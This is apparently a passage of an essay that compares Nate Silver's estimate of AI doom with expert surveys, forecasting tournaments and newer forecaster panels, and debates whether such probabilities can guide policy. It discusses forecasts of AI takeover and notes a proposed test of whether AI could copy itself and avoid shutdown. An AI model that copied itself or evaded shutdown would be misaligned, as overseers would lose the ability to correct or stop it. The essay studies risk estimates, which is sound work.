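Others have moved their dates forward. *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?* (Wennerberg, 2026) reports that the AI Futures Project now expects a superhuman AI researcher sometime in 2027. In response to its forecast, the safety researcher Buck Shlegeris put the chance that misaligned AI would prevent people from living normally within a year at "maybe 20%". His estimate covers wars and other collateral damage as well as death and enslavement, so it is broader than most definitions of p(doom). *Quickly,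 There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Paul Christiano thinks an AI takeover is possible within 6 to 12 months and wants a pause. It also notes that many people are still sceptical.

Silver's reasons for scepticism have held up unevenly. He told ChinaTalk that in pure mathematics an AI could extrapolate logically beyond its training data, but that he was less sure about subjective matters such as politics. AI's recent successes in mathematics are what he would have predicted, and they do little to show that he was wrong about subjective matters. METR's finding that models are also improving on tasks that are hard to score is harder to reconcile with his scepticism. In the summer he said that OpenAI's latest model had begun to show a "spark" of working things out on its own, which suggests that he had noticed something similar in his own work.

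How much this evidence should raise Silver's p(doom) depends on which of the three ChinaTalk futures becomes less likely. If AI that would have astonished us in twenty years does so in two, the total chance of astonishing AI is still 50 percent, and p(doom) rises only because people have less time to prepare. If AI also becomes less likely to stop short of astonishing us, the total rises too. If it rose from 50 to 60 percent, then on the reading in which 30 percent of astonishing AI reaches magnitude 10, p(doom) would rise from 7.5 to 9 percent, which is still within the consensus he cited in January 2025.

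The faster pace does more to weaken his 2024 argument for going ahead with AI, which depended on people having another chance to stop ten years later. If the AI Futures Project is right, AI will be able to take over the work of improving itself about seven years before that chance.

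## How Silver's numbers compare with expert surveys and forecasting tournaments

In January 2025, Silver said his estimate was in line with an expert consensus of 5 to 10 percent. The largest survey of AI researchers at the time supported the figure well, but gave much less support for calling it a consensus. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) surveyed 2,778 people in late 2023 who had published in one of six leading AI venues the year before. They randomly assigned most of them one of three wordings of a question about doom.

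In the plainest version of the question, 1,321 people estimated how likely future advances in AI were to cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". Their median answer was 5 percent and their mean was 16.2 percent. Another 655 people answered the same question for the next 100 years only, with a median of 5 percent and a mean of 14.4 percent. The remaining 661 estimated how likely human inability to control advanced AI was to cause such an outcome. Their median was 10 percent and their mean was 19.4 percent.

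The means are much higher than the medians because a few researchers give answers far above 5 percent, and no answer can fall below zero to offset them. Suppose nine researchers say 0, 1, 1, 2, 5, 5, 10, 30 and 75 percent. The median is the fifth answer, 5 percent, and the mean is 14.3 percent. If the highest answer were 95 instead of 75, the mean would rise to 16.6 and the median would stay at 5. If Silver averaged the researchers' answers as he averages his election models, he would get 14 to 19 percent, which is above the consensus he cited but within his book's range of 2 to 20.

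All three medians are either 5 or 10 percent, the two ends of Silver's range, but individual answers vary widely. In the 100-year version, the upper quartile was 19.9 points above the lower one, so at least a quarter of respondents must have said about 20 percent or more. At least half said 5 percent or less and at least 41 percent said 10 percent or more, so at most 9 percent gave an answer strictly between 5 and 10.

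McCluskey, in his review on Bayesian Investor, thought Silver's word "consensus" might be too strong, because experts disagree about how likely AI is to go rogue and even about whether it would be bad for AI to replace humanity. Field's *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) contrasts the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who puts the risk at 99 percent, with the machine learning pioneer Yann LeCun, who puts it at effectively zero. Field also surveyed AI experts and found that many knew little about the basic ideas of AI safety. According to *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), his results show two camps, one that sees AI as a controllable tool and one that sees it as an uncontrollable agent. A figure of 5 to 10 percent may describe neither camp well. Silver's claim is better supported if he meant only that experts take the danger seriously, since 58 percent of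 the researchers in the 2023 survey gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5 percent chance.

### How far to trust the survey

Some of the results are inconsistent. Extinction caused by people's inability to control AI is one kind of extinction caused by advances in AI, so the question about control should have received lower answers, but it received higher ones. The two means differ by 3.2 points, about 2.7 times the standard error of the difference, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The mention of control probably made respondents think of a particular kind of disaster.

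Respondents also had to suppose that machines would one day do every task better and more cheaply than people, and then divide 100 percent among long-run outcomes from extremely good to extremely bad. The median for "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)" was again 5 percent, but the mean was only 9 percent. This question was conditional on very capable AI and covered a broader set of outcomes, so its answers should have been higher than those to the other questions, unless people expected weaker AI to cause most of the harm. The answers may have been lower because respondents also had to assign probabilities to good outcomes.

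Only 15 percent of the researchers whom Grace and colleagues contacted took part, and those worried about AI may have been more likely to respond. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports an extreme case of this kind of self-selection, a survey of people who had chosen to attend a Harvard event on the subject. Before the event began, their mean answer to a version of the plainest question was 50.5 percent. AI Impacts, which ran the researcher survey, defends it in an *FAQ* that argues the different wordings make the result more robust. If the median researcher sees a 5 percent risk within 100 years, the risk over all time must be at least 5 percent. This argument addresses doubts about any one wording, but it doesn't address possible bias in who replied.

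The median answer to the plainest question was also 5 percent in 2022. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the date by which researchers gave machines an even chance of outperforming people at every task moved from 2060 to 2047. That shift need not change the answer to the plainest question, which has no deadline. Some of the researchers' dates have already proved too late. In 2023 they expected AI to take 27 years to solve a long-standing mathematical problem of the kind that carries a Millennium Prize, and it took about three.

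### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make forecasts more accurate, had 169 people spend up to four months on the risk of the world ending, a question a survey respondent may consider for only a minute. About half were superforecasters and half were experts on AI, nuclear weapons, pandemics and other dangers. They made forecasts, joined teams, wrote out their reasons and tried to persuade one another, with prizes for good arguments.

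The organisers could not wait until 2100 to pay the winners, so they used "reciprocal scoring", which rewards forecasters for predicting the other participants' forecasts. According to Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, extinction meant that AI reduced the human population below 5,000, and catastrophe meant that it killed more than 10 percent of people within five years. For extinction by 2100, the median forecast was 0.38 percent among superforecasters and 3 percent among AI experts. For catastrophe, the medians were 2.13 and 12 percent, respectively.

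Neither question matches Silver's. He counts a dystopia under misaligned AI, even though it might kill nobody, and he would presumably not count a disaster that killed a tenth of humanity if civilisation recovered. His estimate of 5 to 10 percent is between the AI experts' two medians and well above both of the superforecasters'. News reports often leave out the superforecasters. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*, for example, gives the tournament's figure for extinction as nearly 3 percent, which is the median of 29 AI experts. The median of the 88 superforecasters was about an eighth of that.

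The experts may not have been typical of their field. According to the full report, as quoted in comments under the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, about 42 percent of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9 percent of the superforecasters. One commenter adds that 51 percent of the experts dropped out, compared with 19 percent of the superforecasters, so the experts who stayed may have been unusually open to strange ideas.

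The groups hardly converged, even with money offered for changing minds. Silver wrote in his book that the two sides "really didn't get along". McCluskey, who took part, disputes this. He says he got along pretty well with the people he disagreed with, and that everyone who argued about AI seemed sane and fairly competent. He did think the organisers had spread the discussion too thinly, over 59 questions. If his account is typical, bad temper cannot explain why capable people failed to agree, which makes the result more troubling for anyone hoping for a consensus.

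Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues suggest in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (2025) that participants looked for evidence that confirmed what they already believed, since they could not be proved wrong for decades. The people most worried about AI also overestimated how worried others were. In both groups, those who best predicted other people's answers gave lower estimates of risk. The top fifth of superforecasters gave a median estimate of 0.088 percent for extinction by 2100. Hadshar warns that superforecasters are a small social group who talk to one another a lot, so they may have scored well by knowing their friends' opinions.

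### What the two sides disagree about

In April and May 2023 the institute recruited 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, for a smaller experiment in which they worked together for eight weeks. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* reports that the worried group's median for existential catastrophe by 2100 fell from 25 to 20 percent, while the sceptics' rose from 0.10 to 0.12 percent. Existential catastrophe meant only extinction or a collapse that left humanity tiny or destitute for a million years. The institute chose these people because they disagreed, so the figures do not show what experts or superforecasters in general believe.

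The sceptics and the worried group gave similar chances, 90 and 88 percent, that AI would outperform people in more than 95 percent of economically relevant cognitive work by 2100. If a catastrophe requires such AI, dividing each group's probability of catastrophe by these figures gives a rough conditional probability of 0.13 percent for the sceptics and 23 percent for the worried group. With A defined this way, the groups disagree almost entirely about P(D given A).

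The comparison looks different if A is a 10 on Silver's technological Richter scale. The worried group's median estimate of when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450. This supports Mowshowitz's view that people who seem to disagree about safety often disagree about how powerful AI will become. The sceptics expected a long gap between AI that does most jobs and AI that runs the world. They thought killing everyone would remain difficult and that society would respond to warnings. They also distrusted arguments with many steps, whereas the worried group started from the observation that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often been fatal to others.

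The sceptics put a 30 percent chance on AI causing extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being within the next thousand years, and the worried group put it at 40 percent. Even the sceptics could give a higher number than Silver's, depending on how far ahead he is looking and how bad a future has to be to count as a catastrophe.

The researchers also looked for questions that would be answered before 2030 and might settle the argument. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI could copy itself and avoid being shut down. They expected the answer to reduce the disagreement by only about 5 percent.

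### Newer forecasts

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scores the forecasts on the tournament's short-term questions that now have answers. Both the superforecasters and the experts underestimated AI progress. On four measures of that progress, the superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7 percent, and the experts 24.6 percent. One outcome was a gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which the superforecasters had put at 2.3 percent and the experts at 8.6 percent. These results support Silver's decision to trust the specialists, at least on how fast AI would improve.

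In a survey after the tournament, the median superforecaster gave artificial general intelligence a 13 percent chance of arriving by 2070, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines*. When asked to assume that it would arrive by then, the same group put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 1 percent. Even if they had been certain that it would arrive by 2070, their estimate would therefore have been only half of Silver's lowest figure, although extinction is a narrower outcome than the one he estimates.

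Since 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute has run a larger panel of AI scientists, economists, policy researchers and superforecasters, which its *Introducing LEAP* describes as a three-year survey of the same people. One question asks them to rate AI on Silver's scale. In the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), experts on average gave AI a 35 percent chance of being an 8 by 2040, 24 percent of being a 9 and 11 percent of being a 10. Superforecasters gave almost the same answers, with 8.5 percent for a 10. McCluskey's remark that almost nobody expects a 9 does not hold for this panel.

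Silver gives even odds of a very bad outcome if AI reaches a 10. If every such outcome is existential, the experts' 11 percent chance of a 10 by 2040 implies a p(doom) of 5.5 percent by that year, and the superforecasters' figure implies about 4 percent. These results are roughly in line with his consensus figure, and the chance of a 10 after 2040 would raise them.

The panel's own forecasts of disaster depend on how fast AI progresses up to 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives the median expert's estimate of the chance that, at some point before 2100, AI causes the deaths of more than 10 percent of humanity within five years. The estimate is 2 percent if progress is slow and 10 percent if it is rapid, meaning that AI matches or surpasses the best people at both mental and physical work. The tournament's AI experts had said 12 percent in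 2022 without any such condition, so the broader panel seems somewhat less alarmed, even after four years of fast progress.

*The Economics of p(doom)* reports that in March 2026, users of Metaculus, a website that pools its users' forecasts, collectively gave a 5 percent chance of human extinction or near-extinction by 2100, with AI accounting for about 3 of those 5 percentage points.

| Source | Who answered | Outcome | Period | Estimate |
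|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silver, 2024 | Silver | Doom, loosely defined | None given | 2–20% |
| Silver, January 2025 | Silver, on the expert consensus | End of civilisation, or dystopia under misaligned AI | None given | 5–10% |
| Grace and colleagues, 2023 | 1,321 AI researchers | Extinction or severe disempowerment | No limit | Median 5%, mean 16.2% |
| Grace and colleagues, 2023 | 655 AI researchers | The same | 100 years | Median 5%, mean 14.4% |
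| Grace and colleagues, 2023 | 661 AI researchers | The same, through inability to control AI | No limit | Median 10%, mean 19.4% |
| Tournament, 2022 | 88 superforecasters | Population below 5,000 | By 2100 | Median 0.38% |
| Tournament, 2022 | 29 AI experts | Population below 5,000 | By 2100 | Median 3% |
| Tournament, 2022 | 88 superforecasters | Over 10% of people die within five years | By 2100 | Median 2.13% |
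| Tournament, 2022 | 30 AI experts | Over 10% of people die within five years | By 2100 | Median 12% |
| Collaboration, 2023 | 11 sceptics | Extinction or lasting collapse | By 2100 | Median 0.12% |
| Collaboration, 2023 | 11 worried experts | Extinction or lasting collapse | By 2100 | Median 20% |
| Expert panel, 2026 | AI experts | Over 10% of people die within five years | By 2100 | Median 2% if progress is slow, 10% if rapid |
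| Metaculus, March 2026 | Website users | Extinction or near-extinction | By 2100 | About 3% |

### Whether such a number can guide policy

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in 2024 that probabilities of AI extinction are too unreliable to guide policy. Astronomers can estimate the risk of an asteroid strike from past impacts and tested physics, but forecasters of AI extinction have only personal judgement. Narayanan and Kapoor thought that expressing this judgement as a number makes it look more solid than it is. They also thought that a government should not impose costly restrictions based on beliefs that reasonable people can reject.

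There is evidence that the way a question is asked can strongly affect these estimates. Grace and colleagues cite an experiment in which it changed college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI by a factor of almost a million. People gave much lower estimates after seeing examples of very unlikely events. A Forecasting Research Institute employee, commenting on the institute's announcement, expected a smaller effect on experts, who already had views, and on superforecasters, who are used to probabilities. Another commenter replied that an effect a thousand times smaller would still matter enormously.

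Grace and colleagues respond to this kind of doubt by saying that educated guesses are all anyone has, and that researchers' guesses should count as one piece of evidence among several. A government that declines to use a probability still has to decide whether to act, and its decision will make sense only for some values of the risk. Suppose a safety rule would cut the chance of catastrophe by a tenth, but would do society as much harm as a 0.1 percent chance of catastrophe. The rule is worth having if p(doom) is above 1 percent. Silver's whole range of 2 to 20 percent is above that threshold, so his uncertainty would not affect the decision, but the superforecasters' 0.38 percent is below it. Narayanan and Kapoor's objection is strongest in cases like this, where the decision depends on which group to believe and no one can show which is right.

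### Whether Silver's election record carries over

Even election forecasts are hard to check. The political scientists Justin Grimmer, Dean Knox and Sean Westwood found in 2024 that it may take decades to tell how good forecasts of American presidential elections are, because the elections happen only every four years. Silver answered that primaries and congressional races supply much more data. They do, but races held on the same day are not independent tests, because polls that miss in one state tend to miss in the same direction in others.

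A single result is weak evidence of which forecaster is better, so it takes many to build a track record. In 2016, Silver gave Donald Trump a 29 percent chance of winning the election, while prediction markets implied around 17 percent. Someone who had found the two forecasts equally credible should have been about 63 percent confident after Trump won that Silver's was better.

A p(doom) estimate can be checked against at most one outcome, and if that outcome is a catastrophe, there may be nobody left to check it. The more likely outcome, a century without catastrophe, would tell us almost nothing about which estimate was better. Someone who finds 2 percent and 20 percent equally credible as the chance of catastrophe by 2100 should lower their confidence in the 20 percent estimate only from 50 to 45 percent if the century ends safely.

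Silver's skill with elections is little help in choosing between his p(doom) and a much lower or higher one, because good short-term forecasters can evidently hold almost any view of the long-term danger. In the tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute found correlations close to zero between participants' accuracy on the 38 questions with known answers and their estimates of long-term risk, including risk from AI. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* describes another group, whose median forecasts of AI's performance on research tasks in 2025 were mostly accurate. Three-quarters of that group gave extremely bad outcomes more than a 10 percent chance.
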